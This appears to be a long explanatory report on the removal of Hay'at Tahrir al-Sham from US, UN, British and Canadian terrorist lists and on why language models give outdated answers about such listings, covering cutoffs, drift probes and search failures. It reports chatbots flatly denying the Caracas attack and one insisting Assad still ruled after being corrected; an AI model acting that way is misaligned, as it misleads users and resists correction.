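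A Council resolution is in one respect easier to pass than a decision of the sanctions committee, although Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, calls it a "higher procedural threshold". A resolution passes with nine votes out of 15 unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it, so China could express its doubts by abstaining and still let the removal go through. In the committee, any member's objection would have stopped it. By February 2026 China had dropped its objection to removing HTS.

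Beijing's reasons are not public. Ungar thought it hesitated less because of HTS than to gain influence over how the Syrian government dealt with the Uyghur fighters. If so, the length of time HTS stayed on the UN list after Assad's fall reflects bargaining over a different group rather than a finding that HTS was still dangerous.

### The reasons officials gave

The formal notice that ended the FTO designation has two substantive sentences and gives no reason. In it, Rubio (2025) cites the general provision on revocation without saying whether he relied on changed circumstances or on national security. In his press statement, *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay'at Tahrir Al-Sham*, Rubio (2025) pointed to the group's announced dissolution and the Syrian government's commitment to fight terrorism. He also tied the decision to President Trump's promise in May of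 sanctions relief for Syria. The former official in Just Security thought that the law lets a Secretary remove a group for any reason, and believed that Rubio had used this discretion.

British ministers mostly gave reasons of national interest. In the government's announcement of 21 October 2025, *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*, they said the decision would help Britain work with Syria on fighting ISIS, on migration and on destroying the chemical weapons left from Assad's rule. The statement to Parliament added one finding about the group itself. A committee of officials from across government had concluded that it was "no longer accurate" to treat HTS as another name for al-Qaeda. That was the only ground on which Britain had banned HTS, so the finding alone would arguably have been enough to justify lifting the ban.

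Canada reviewed 18 listed groups in November 2025 and removed only HTS. The official explanation in *Regulations Amending the Regulations Establishing a List of Entities* (Canada Gazette, 2025) cited the group's announced dissolution, its former members' entry into a broader transitional government, and the American and British removals. By law, the cabinet had to be satisfied that there were no longer reasonable grounds to believe that HTS "has knowingly carried out" terrorist activity, or was acting for or with a group that had. But al-Nusra's 2012 bombings are not in doubt, and dissolving the group did not change the fact that they happened. The government seems to have applied a test about past conduct as if it were about the present, which is sensible policy but not the most natural reading of the wording.

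In August 2026, Rubio noted in *Rescission of Syria’s Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026) that the new Syrian government had joined the international coalition against ISIS in November 2025 and carried out operations against ISIS, al-Qaeda, Hizballah and groups aligned with Iran. He described the two removals that day as ending "the final major barriers for private sector investment in Syria". Al-Sharaa welcomed the news, saying it shook off a "dark stain", according to Euronews' *US terror list removal 'shakes off dark stain' from Syria, al-Sharaa says* (2026).

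Removing Syria from the list of state sponsors of terrorism was a separate act from removing HTS, though both happened on the same day and many headlines merged them. The state-sponsor list covers governments. The US added Syria because of the policies of the Assad family's government, 33 years before it listed al-Nusra. President Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026 that he meant to end Syria's designation, starting a mandatory 45-day wait. Ending the SDGT listing of HTS required no such wait.

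### The objections

In Just Security, the same former official, whose office had listed al-Nusra in 2012, made the most detailed case against the US removal. He accepted that the FTO revocation was lawful and that Assad's fall called for rethinking sanctions. But he considered the decision risky because HTS had come out of both ISIS and al-Qaeda, its forces had taken part in abuses against the Druze minority in 2025, and foreign fighters from three groups in al-Qaeda's network had helped it win the war. A UN monitoring report from February 2025 said nearly half of HTS forces were reportedly aligned with al-Qaeda's ideology.

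That report is compatible with the monitors' later conclusion that there were no active ties, because fighters can share al-Qaeda's beliefs in an organization that takes no orders from it. Which finding should count for more depends on the purpose of the listing. The lack of ties removes most of the reason for a UN listing. An FTO listing also depends on capability and intent, and the beliefs of thousands of armed men are relevant to intent. The July 2025 monitoring report itself noted that many lower-level HTS members held more extreme views than al-Sharaa or Khattab.

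On the day US officials removed HTS from the SDGT list, they relisted two of its former affiliates on other grounds. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, identified them as Sa'd al-Ka'bi, listed for supporting al-Qaeda, and Jamal Zayniyah, listed for acting on behalf of Hurras al-Din, an al-Qaeda offshoot in Syria. Their earlier listings had rested on their connection to HTS, which would have made little sense as a basis once HTS was off the list. Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026), a note from another law firm, adds that several other people who held positions in HTS or its predecessors are still under US sanctions. Listing individuals lets a government pursue dangerous people without cutting off a whole administration, but only the people it has identified.

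The former official also argued that the SDGT designation gave Washington leverage, because it could still threaten HTS's leaders with sanctions if they misbehaved. He wanted firm guarantees that ISIS and al-Qaeda would get no sanctuary in Syria before the US gave up that leverage. The administration waited 13 months and then cited counterterrorism operations, so it partly did what he asked. The wait mostly hurt Syrians, since banks and investors had to rely on a license that the Treasury could withdraw.

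Critics in Britain focused more on the new Syrian government's record than on al-Qaeda. Britain lifted the ban despite official reservations about how that government had handled violence on the coast and in the southern city of Sweida, according to The National's *UK removes Hayat Tahrir Al Sham from terror list* (2025). Ministers answered that they would judge the government by its actions and could ban HTS again.

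Abdulghany also worried about the precedent. He knew of no earlier case in which the UN had fully delisted a group it had described as al-Qaeda's branch after that group took over a state. HTS left the UN list less than 15 months after seizing Damascus, and nobody has published the standard it met. Other armed groups may conclude that winning a war is the quickest way off the list, but the precedent is narrower because HTS also had a US administration pressing its case in the Security Council. The Taliban won their war too and have ruled Afghanistan since 2021, yet they are still under a UN sanctions regime of their own.

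### What was true at six training cutoffs

Suppose six language models differ only in their training cutoffs, and each has perfectly learned everything public through the last day of its cutoff month. In December 2026, a reader turns off web search and asks each model whether HTS is a designated terrorist organization. The middle column gives the correct answer at each model's cutoff. The last column assumes that nothing changed between early October 2026 and December, since in early October there was no sign of further change to the group's status.

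| Training cutoff | Correct answer on that date | What would mislead a reader in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Yes. HTS is an armed group fighting the Assad government, and the US (on both lists), the UN, Britain and Canada all list it. | All of these listings have ended. Assad has fallen, HTS has announced its dissolution, and its former leader is president. |
| March 2025 | Yes, on all the same lists, even though HTS has overthrown Assad and announced its dissolution. Al-Sharaa, the interim president, is under UN and US sanctions himself. | All of the listings, including al-Sharaa's. |
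| September 2025 | It depends on the list. The US has revoked the FTO designation, but HTS is still an SDGT and still on the UN, British and Canadian lists. | The SDGT, UN, British and Canadian listings, and the sanctions on al-Sharaa. |
| January 2026 | It depends on the list. HTS is off the FTO list, the British proscribed list and the Canadian Criminal Code list. It is still an SDGT and on the UN list, so British and Canadian sanctions also remain. Al-Sharaa is off the UN and US lists. | The SDGT and UN listings, and the British and Canadian sanctions that depended on the UN entry. |
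| April 2026 | It depends on the list. The UN has removed HTS, but it is still an SDGT, and Americans need a license to deal with it. | The SDGT listing and the need for a license. |
| September 2026 | No, not by the US, the UN, Britain or Canada. Russia still bans HTS, and some former members are under sanctions as individuals. | Nothing, unless a list has changed since. |

Until the last row, it was also correct to call Syria a state sponsor of terrorism under US law.

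All of the outdated answers present HTS as listed by bodies that have since removed it. The direction of the error depends on the group's history. A model with a 2023 cutoff would wrongly present the Houthis as unlisted by the US, because they were on neither US list that year and are now on the FTO list.

An error can be harder to notice when the rest of the answer is correct. A reader who gets a chatbot answer in which Assad is still fighting HTS will see at once that the information is old. The April 2026 answer is much more convincing because it distinguishes between the lists and mentions a UN decision from February 2026. It gets only the US status wrong, but that is the part that matters to an American company deciding whether to sign a contract in Damascus, and nothing else in the answer would prompt anyone to check it.

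An answer based on careless reporting can also become correct by accident. Suppose a model with the September 2025 cutoff had learned from news reports that overlooked the SDGT listing. Its answer would be that the US no longer designated HTS at all, which was false then but is correct in December 2026. A model that had learned the facts accurately would answer that HTS was still listed as an SDGT, which is wrong in December 2026.

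## How a model stores a group's status and why it goes out of date

The six models in the previous table had learned everything public up to their cutoffs, so all their errors came from later changes. Real models also make mistakes about changes before their cutoffs, because old descriptions of a group usually outnumber new ones in the training text.

### Status as a function of group, list and date

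S(g, L, t) is the status of group g on list L at date t. It equals 1 if the group is on the list that day and 0 if it isn't. On 1 January 2026, for example, HTS had a status of 0 on the FTO list and 1 on the SDGT list.

Database researchers call this kind of rule a temporal functional dependency, meaning that on any given date some attributes determine the value of another. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to generate test questions automatically. One of its rules is that a country and an office together determine a single office-holder. For designations, the group and the list together determine the status.

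Temporal drift is a difference between two values of this function. If c is a model's training cutoff, a group's status has drifted when

S(g, L, c) ≠ S(g, L, now).

For the model with the April 2026 cutoff in the previous table, HTS's status has drifted from 1 to 0 on the SDGT list but not on the FTO list, where it was already 0.

The definition compares only two dates, so it misses a status that changed and then changed back. A model with a cutoff at the end of January 2021 would correctly answer that the Houthis are an FTO, but its training data would contain nothing about the four-year gap in their listing. The gap matters legally because a person's liability for material support can depend on whether the group was listed at the time. Models often give a correct answer with a wrong date. In Kim and colleagues' tests of eight models from 2024 or earlier, this happened 21.7% of the time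 on average.

### Old text outweighs new text

A model stores a group's status in parameters that reflect its training text, not in a table, and most of the text about a delisted group dates from before its removal. Writers had been calling al-Nusra or HTS a designated terrorist organization for more than twelve years when the US revoked the FTO designation in July 2025. A model with a cutoff two months later would have trained on those years of writing but only two months of reports about the revocation.

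Suppose 10,000 pages in the training data describe the group as listed and 200 report its removal. If training simply reproduced those proportions, "yes" would be 50 times as probable as "no" when a model was asked, without a date, whether the group is listed. In practice, a model can learn that a later document overrides an earlier one, and developers can give recent text more weight. But the imbalance still favors the old answer, and articles about a removal add to it because they nearly always mention the original designation.

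Old pages also stay online. A US federal courts website carries a copy of the State Department's list from August 2017 that shows al-Nusrah Front as a current FTO. A developer collecting web pages in 2026 could add that page to the training data as though it were new. Even careful sources can be wrong about a removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO)* (2024) lists the Abu Nidal Organization first among the groups "currently designated", nearly seven years after the US removed it.

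The date of a removal is also hard for a model to learn because it doesn't follow from anything else. A model can work out that a group called an "Islamist militia" is probably armed, but it can only memorize that a revocation took effect on 8 July. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue mathematically that a model needs more examples as the number of such unrelated facts grows, and that a model of limited size will make errors on rare ones. Their theorems assume random, independent facts. Designations are somewhat more regular, but the argument fits the exact dates fairly well.

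Models' knowledge also goes out of date in other fields where official advice changes. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built two sets of questions to test whether models had memorized medical recommendations that newer research had replaced. Liu, Cao and Li, in *RAG or Learning?*, warn that changing facts lead to "temporally inconsistent reasoning" as well as outdated answers. A single answer can mix facts from different periods. For example, a model might correctly name al-Sharaa as Syria's president but then describe HTS as a rebel group that the US lists as an FTO.

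Outdated training data doesn't explain every wrong answer about a designation. For example, a model may answer that the ANC was on the FTO list until 2008. That claim was never true, but the model learned it from the many pages that repeat it, and a newer model could easily make the same mistake.

### Where a model's knowledge really ends

Developers often publish a training cutoff, but a model's knowledge of a subject can become sparse much earlier. Researchers call the date up to which a model has good coverage its effective cutoff. One reason the two dates differ is the age of the pages in the training data. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Jeffrey Cheng and others, who found that large web collections contain a lot of outdated content and many near-duplicate documents. A collection made in 2024 can therefore mostly reflect earlier years.

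LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff by asking it about news events. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them and selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They kept questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know". A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with two human annotators' on a sample of 500 questions.

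The researchers then ordered the scores by event date and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates where the average score shifts abruptly. It can find more than one such date in the same model.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops found by the benchmark | Share of questions the model declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
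| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |

The stated cutoffs for Grok-4 and GPT-4o are about right. GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge of events mostly ends ten months before its stated cutoff, and Llama 3.1 8B's nine months before. Claude Sonnet 4 had only partial knowledge of the news from the nearly two years before its stated cutoff. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events.

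Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4's answer was about a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, two years before the drop in the benchmark results.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early, partial drop marks the end of one phase of a model's training, with later phases adding less text. That may be true of some models, but at least thirteen models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. The companies may have used similar web data that thins out at that point, or the benchmark's questions may get harder then. The late drops, which differ from model to model and often fall near the stated cutoffs, are better evidence.

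The benchmark also measures knowledge of prominent news in English. Just over half of its questions come from two British outlets, the Independent and the Daily Mail. A notice in the Federal Register about a little-known group gets far less coverage than a celebrity's death, so a model's effective cutoff for designations is probably earlier than its cutoff for news. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on terrorist lists, and Pęzik and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

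A model that declines many questions can still give outdated answers about a group's status. Developers can train a model to reply that it doesn't know when it has no information about an event after its cutoff. But the model has a well-learned answer to "Is HTS a designated terrorist organization?", and nothing in the question points to a recent event. One of the benchmark's grading problems involves the same kind of error. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", and the researchers warn that their grader could give such an answer a high score.

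An outdated fact can affect an answer even when the user doesn't ask about it. In a test that Pęzik and colleagues describe, Llama 3.1 70B advised on lead levels in factory workers' blood using older US standards, without mentioning a stricter European limit from February 2024. Similarly, an aid worker who asks how to arrange payments to a local authority in Syria might get advice that depends on an old terrorist listing but doesn't mention it.

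### Looking for outdated facts inside the model

A model's internal workings might reveal that a fact is old even when its wording doesn't. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested this on 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company. They took the full history of each post from Wikidata, a public database, as it stood in April 2026, and wrote 3,511 questions about particular years from 2010 to 2026. They used six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

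The researchers compared each answer with the history of the post. If the post had changed hands since the model's cutoff, a wrong answer could name either a former holder or someone who had never held it. They call the second kind of error confabulation. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. Asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named a man who doesn't appear in the club's history.

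Stale recall ordinarily means giving an answer that used to be true. The paper uses the term more narrowly, only for answers that name someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff, as Tuchel had. If the person still held the post at the cutoff but has since been replaced, the paper calls the answer "obsolete-current". A model with an April 2026 cutoff that calls HTS an SDGT is giving an obsolete-current answer, a category the paper leaves out of its main comparisons between stale recall and invention.

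By the paper's counts, about 72% of the six models' wrong answers on changed facts were invented. Larger models may invent less, since the share was only about half for Gemma-2-9B, the biggest model in the study. The models also sometimes gave outdated answers about facts that had not changed since the cutoff. On these facts, they gave a name from the wrong period 1,903 times and the correct answer 2,615 times. Some of the questions were about past years, so the wrong name was not always an older one. In one case where it was older, Llama-2 answered that Toshiba owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, though Sharp owned it by then and the model's cutoff was two years later.

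#### The drift probe

Each layer of a model represents every token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Elbadry and colleagues trained probes on activations from the start of each answer, with labels showing whether the fact had changed since that model's cutoff. They then tested the probes on facts the probes had not been trained on.

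The six probes had an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.89, with scores ranging from 0.83 to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed fact than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

Probes scored 0.94 or more on an earlier version of the test, but it was too easy. A fact can only change after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by detecting which year the question mentioned. The researchers therefore restricted the test to years after each model's cutoff, and scores fell by 0.07 on average. Even within those years, a fact is more likely to have changed by a later year, so the year may still raise the scores somewhat.

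#### Why confidence is a poor guide

Methods that measure uncertainty performed close to chance, with average AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.57. One uses token entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability across many possible next tokens. Another uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. A model that has learned an outdated answer well gives it every time, so the answer scores as reliable.

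Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones. A cutoff set to flag unusually high entropy missed 55% of the stale answers, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the typical correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues also traced how the layers build up an answer and found nearly the same pattern for stale and invented answers. This helps explain why the output doesn't distinguish the two, although a separate probe on the activations could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

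These entropy figures show that uncertainty separates stale answers from correct ones to some extent, which seems to conflict with an AUROC near 0.5. The likely explanation is that the models also got many unchanged facts wrong and were uncertain about those too. Uncertainty can then indicate that an answer is unreliable, but not whether the cause is a change in the world. The cause may not matter much if the only decision is whether to look something up.

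The paper also argues that uncertainty methods can't detect drift even in principle. In activation space, the drift probe's direction is almost at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those directions hardly changed the probe's AUROC, but neither did removing random ones. Taking away a few of a model's thousands of dimensions rarely does much damage, so this result is weaker evidence of independence than the paper suggests.

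#### What the probe can detect

A model whose parameters were fixed in 2023 can't contain information about what happened in 2025, so the probe must be using something in the model that tends to go with later change, such as a post that changes hands often or early reports about a likely successor. The paper's experiments support this. When the researchers strengthened a drift direction in the activations, the outdated answer became less likely, and the current holder's score rose or stayed about the same. They concluded that this direction reflects competition between possible holders "rather than staleness specifically". Removing it changed none of 300 answers from Llama-2, so that model seems to barely use it.

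Elbadry and colleagues cite another test as proof that the probe reads the model's own knowledge. They took facts that had changed between two models' cutoffs and asked both models the same question. In all twelve pairs of models, the older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that reflected that model's cutoff. A probe that had only learned which years and posts go with the label "changed" could produce a similar result.

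There is also evidence that models carry some information about when they learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov (2026) trained a model on six sets of made-up facts, one after another. A probe could then distinguish the first set from the last with more than 90% accuracy. But the probe detected the order of training, which can differ from the order of publication because developers usually mix old and new documents. A model may have trained on a 2014 article about al-Nusra after a 2025 article about its delisting.

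The most practical use of a drift probe would be to trigger a web search only when a stored fact looks old. *The Geometry of Forgetting* claims that this gives accuracy comparable to existing methods with fewer searches, but it reports no figures for such a test, so the claim is unsupported for now.

The models in the study are far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers call it an open question whether their findings hold at that scale. They tested four kinds of fact, none of them a terrorist designation. With designations, it would also be harder to tell outdated recall from a guess or an invention. A group is either on a list or off it, whereas a question about a coach's job can have dozens of wrong answers. Once a group's status has changed, both possible answers have been true at some time, so a lucky guess or an invention looks the same as outdated recall. A test would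 have to ask for details such as the date of the listing or the official who signed it.

### How often a stored status is out of date

A rough estimate is possible for the FTO list. Suppose that every listing has the same constant chance of revocation, λ per year. Over a very short period d, the listing survives with probability 1 − λd. Dividing a longer period Δt into n short ones and multiplying gives (1 − λΔt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λΔt) as n grows. The chance that the US has revoked a listing that was in force at the model's cutoff, Δt years ago, is therefore

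1 − exp(−λΔt).

λ is the number of revocations divided by the number of group-years, where a group-year is one group on the list for one year. There were 21 revocations between October 1997 and September 2025. Over those 28 years, the list grew from about 28 names to 81. If it grew steadily, it averaged about 54 names, which makes roughly 1,500 group-years and gives λ = 21 / 1,500 = 0.014.

| Years since the cutoff | Chance that a given listing has ended | Expected number out of 81 listings |
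|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2 |
| 3 | 4.1% | 3 |
| 5 | 6.8% | 5 |

The estimate of λ rests on only 21 revocations, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 0.009 to 0.021. The real uncertainty is larger because removals come in batches, such as the five in May 2022. The estimate roughly fits recent removals. The Congressional Research Service counted 76 current FTOs in February 2025, and HTS is the only group known to have left the list between then and July 2026.

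Most facts used to test models change much faster than FTO listings. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked the answer keys of five popular question sets against the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched, though some of these mismatches are checking errors, since the checking was about 90% accurate. In SelfAware, a two-year-old set, the figure was 28%, ten times the estimate for FTO listings over the same period. Jiang and colleagues also found that newer models are marked wrong for correct answers when the keys are old. With a 2024 quiz about terrorist lists, this would happen to a model that had learned of the HTS revocation.

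A low rate of drift also makes a drift probe less useful for warning people. Suppose a probe catches 80% of changed facts and wrongly flags 20% of unchanged ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 allows. Out of 1,000 stored listings from two years ago, about 28 have ended. The probe would flag 22 of those and 194 listings still in force, so nine flags in ten would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a search, but not if it shows the user a warning.

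The formula leaves out groups added to a list after the cutoff, and lately there have been far more additions than removals. A model with a May 2025 cutoff would not have stored as FTOs any of the eighteen groups that the US had added by July 2026. That model now wrongly describes groups as unlisted much more often than it wrongly describes them as listed.

### Groups that have won a war, signed a peace or dissolved

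The rate also varies widely between groups. For the 28 designations from October 1997, λ is about 0.026, since 15 have ended over roughly 580 group-years. For all later designations, it is below 0.007. At a constant rate of 0.014, a typical listing would last about 71 years, but that figure doesn't help predict how long a group that has just taken over a capital city will stay listed.

Past cases give a sense of how much the removal rate λ can change. If λ is constant, the average wait until removal is 1/λ, so a five-year wait corresponds to a rate of 0.2 per year. The table applies this to HTS and the FARC, counting from the event that changed each group's position.

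| Case | Wait until removal | Corresponding λ | Chance of removal within two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FTO listing | 71 years | 0.014 | 2.8% |
| FARC on the FTO list, after the 2016 peace agreement | 5 years | 0.2 | 33% |
| HTS on the SDGT list, after Assad's fall | 20 months | 0.6 | 69% |
| HTS on the FTO list, after Assad's fall | 7 months | 1.7 | 97% |

A single case can't establish a rate, and these figures are too high for such groups in general because they come from two groups that were removed from the lists. The Tamil Tigers stayed on the FTO list after their defeat, and Jemaah Islamiyah stayed on it after its leaders announced its dissolution. Dissolution in particular seems to make removal likely eventually, but not quickly. Still, even a tenth of the rate for HTS on the FTO list would be twelve times the average.

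A peace agreement can also lead to new listings, as it did for the FARC's two successor groups. A model with a cutoff one day before the US removed the FARC would wrongly describe the FARC as listed and both successors as unlisted.

People also ask more about groups that are in the news. Suppose a tenth of all questions about listed groups concern one whose λ is 0.6, and the rest concern groups with the average rate. Two years after the cutoff, about 9% of the questions would be about a listing that has ended, more than three times the 2.8% expected if every group had the average rate.

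How much a model's stored knowledge can help depends on whether its training cutoff falls before or after the event. A model with a March 2025 cutoff would still have HTS listed as a terrorist group, but its training data would also include the fall of Assad, which made a change of status much more likely.

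## Looking up the current status: search tools and their failures

A model with an April 2026 training cutoff has HTS stored as an SDGT, but the US ended that listing in August 2026. If someone asks the model in October 2026 whether HTS is a terrorist organization, it can reliably give the right answer only by looking it up. A chatbot with web search can still get this wrong if it doesn't search, finds the wrong page, or finds the right page but repeats the old answer.

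### Today's date and the decision to search

A model's parameters don't track the current date, so the model can't calculate how old its stored knowledge is unless the software around it adds today's date to its input. Chatbot apps commonly add the date, but a company that builds its own assistant on a model may forget to.

The software also gives the model a description of the search tool, so the model can generate a search request instead of an answer. Models differ widely in how often they do this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 user prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

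Developers' instructions explain part of the variation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. But GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on only 169 prompts with o4-mini's instructions, so the models' training seems to matter more.

Amani and colleagues concluded that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because the answers they gave without searching scored higher for factual accuracy. This evidence is weak because those prompts may have been easier. The study also used language models as graders, and a grader with old knowledge could mark an outdated answer as correct.

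The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believed were after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but on only 77% to 82% of those that didn't. Mistral Small searched on 34% of questions with a time cue and 2% of those without one.

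The question "Is HTS a terrorist organization?" contains no time cue. It also resembles a question about one day's news less than it resembles the study's 200 textbook questions, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for only 1% of the textbook questions, so the search rate for the HTS question could be well below 77%. A reliable drift probe could trigger a search without a cue in the wording.

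Models don't always search, even when a question includes the word "current". *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 288 questions like "Who is the current CEO of Company X?", all with answers that had changed since the models' cutoffs. In the latest tests, from August 2026, the models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

### Chatbots that denied the attack on Caracas

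On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked the free default versions of several chatbots about it, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The search service Perplexity also denied it and suggested that reports of a capture came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

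Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed the wrong answers on ChatGPT searching inconsistently.

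This inference rests on a single repeat of the question. OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's search settings between the two attempts, or ChatGPT could have searched on 3 January and found poor pages. In either case, the training cutoff would not be the main cause, because it was the same on both days.

Chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and money. Automated systems decide when a search is worthwhile, and companies don't disclose how these systems work. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it devoted fewer resources to the answer. The Tow Center argued that if a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a plain question about current events is a product defect. That seems right, because users can't predict when a chatbot will skip the search.

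A flat denial does more harm than an ordinary outdated answer, because it can persuade someone who has read accurate news that the news was fake. *AI often gives incorrect answers* (tuenews, 2025) describes another case, in which a chatbot said that Assad was still Syria's president long after al-Sharaa had replaced him. When a tuenews staff member pointed out the error, the chatbot at first insisted that it was right.

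### Bad queries and the wrong pages

When a chatbot searches, the results depend a lot on its query. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots usually turned long prompts into queries of fewer than 10 to 15 words. A short query like "HTS terrorist designation" matches years of old articles, whereas "HTS SDGT removal August 2026" would favor recent ones. Chatbots often add names and dates in later rounds of searching, but one that finds a plausible page in the first round may stop there.

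The same query can also bring up different pages on different services. Reddit and YouTube, neither of which is an authoritative source on a group's legal status, were among the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's search results but never appeared in Claude's.

In Kale's tests, no model answered more than 72% of the "current" questions correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 44% of the failures after a search came from poor queries, 40% from outdated or otherwise inadequate sources, and 16% from misusing good information. Kale also ran a simpler system that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 71% to 91%. GPT-5 had failed to search on only 8% of the questions, so most of the 20-point gap must have come from the searches themselves.

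A model whose stored answer is out of date can get a changed status right only by searching and then answering correctly. The chance of this is s × r, where s is the chance that it searches and r is the chance that it answers correctly after searching. For GPT-5 in Kale's test, this was 0.92 × 0.775 = 0.71. If s fell to 0.80 because the question had no time cue, the result would be 0.62.

A model's stated confidence doesn't help much either. On a separate set of questions about fixed facts, Kale found that access to search made the models more accurate but more overconfident. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.08 to 0.21.

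#### The Stanford audit

The largest of these tests is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). For 14 days in February 2026, the researchers used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles, with 25 questions a day for each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Six chatbots with web search each answered all 2,100 questions. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 scored 85.0%.

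Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that chatbots had an average error rate of 20.7% for Hindi and between 8.7% and 11.1% for the other five services. Without GPT-4o mini, the rate was about 16% for Hindi and 5% to 8% for the others. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages with different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% because it had found an English industry site that gave 10% to 12%. Someone who asks in Hindi about a group on India's own terrorist list could get an answer based on an English page about the US lists.

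Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight types. The last column of the table adds an invented example of each type for a question about HTS.

| Type of error | Number | Share | Example for HTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | 581 | 38.8% | The search finds nothing about the SDGT removal. |
| Related but different source | 490 | 32.7% | The answer relies on an article about the FTO revocation. |
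| Badly formatted answer | 137 | 9.2% | The chatbot finds the right status but garbles the reply. |
| Model's own beliefs or reasoning prevail over the source | 123 | 8.2% | The chatbot reads that the US has removed HTS but answers that it is still listed. |
| Wrong person or organization | 67 | 4.5% | The chatbot takes the removal of al-Sharaa for the removal of HTS. |
| Misread source | 49 | 3.3% | The chatbot gives the date of Rubio's memo as the date the revocation took effect. |
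| Wrong time | 27 | 1.8% | The chatbot treats an article from 2025 as current. |
| Lost qualifier | 23 | 1.5% | A plan to remove HTS becomes a completed removal. |

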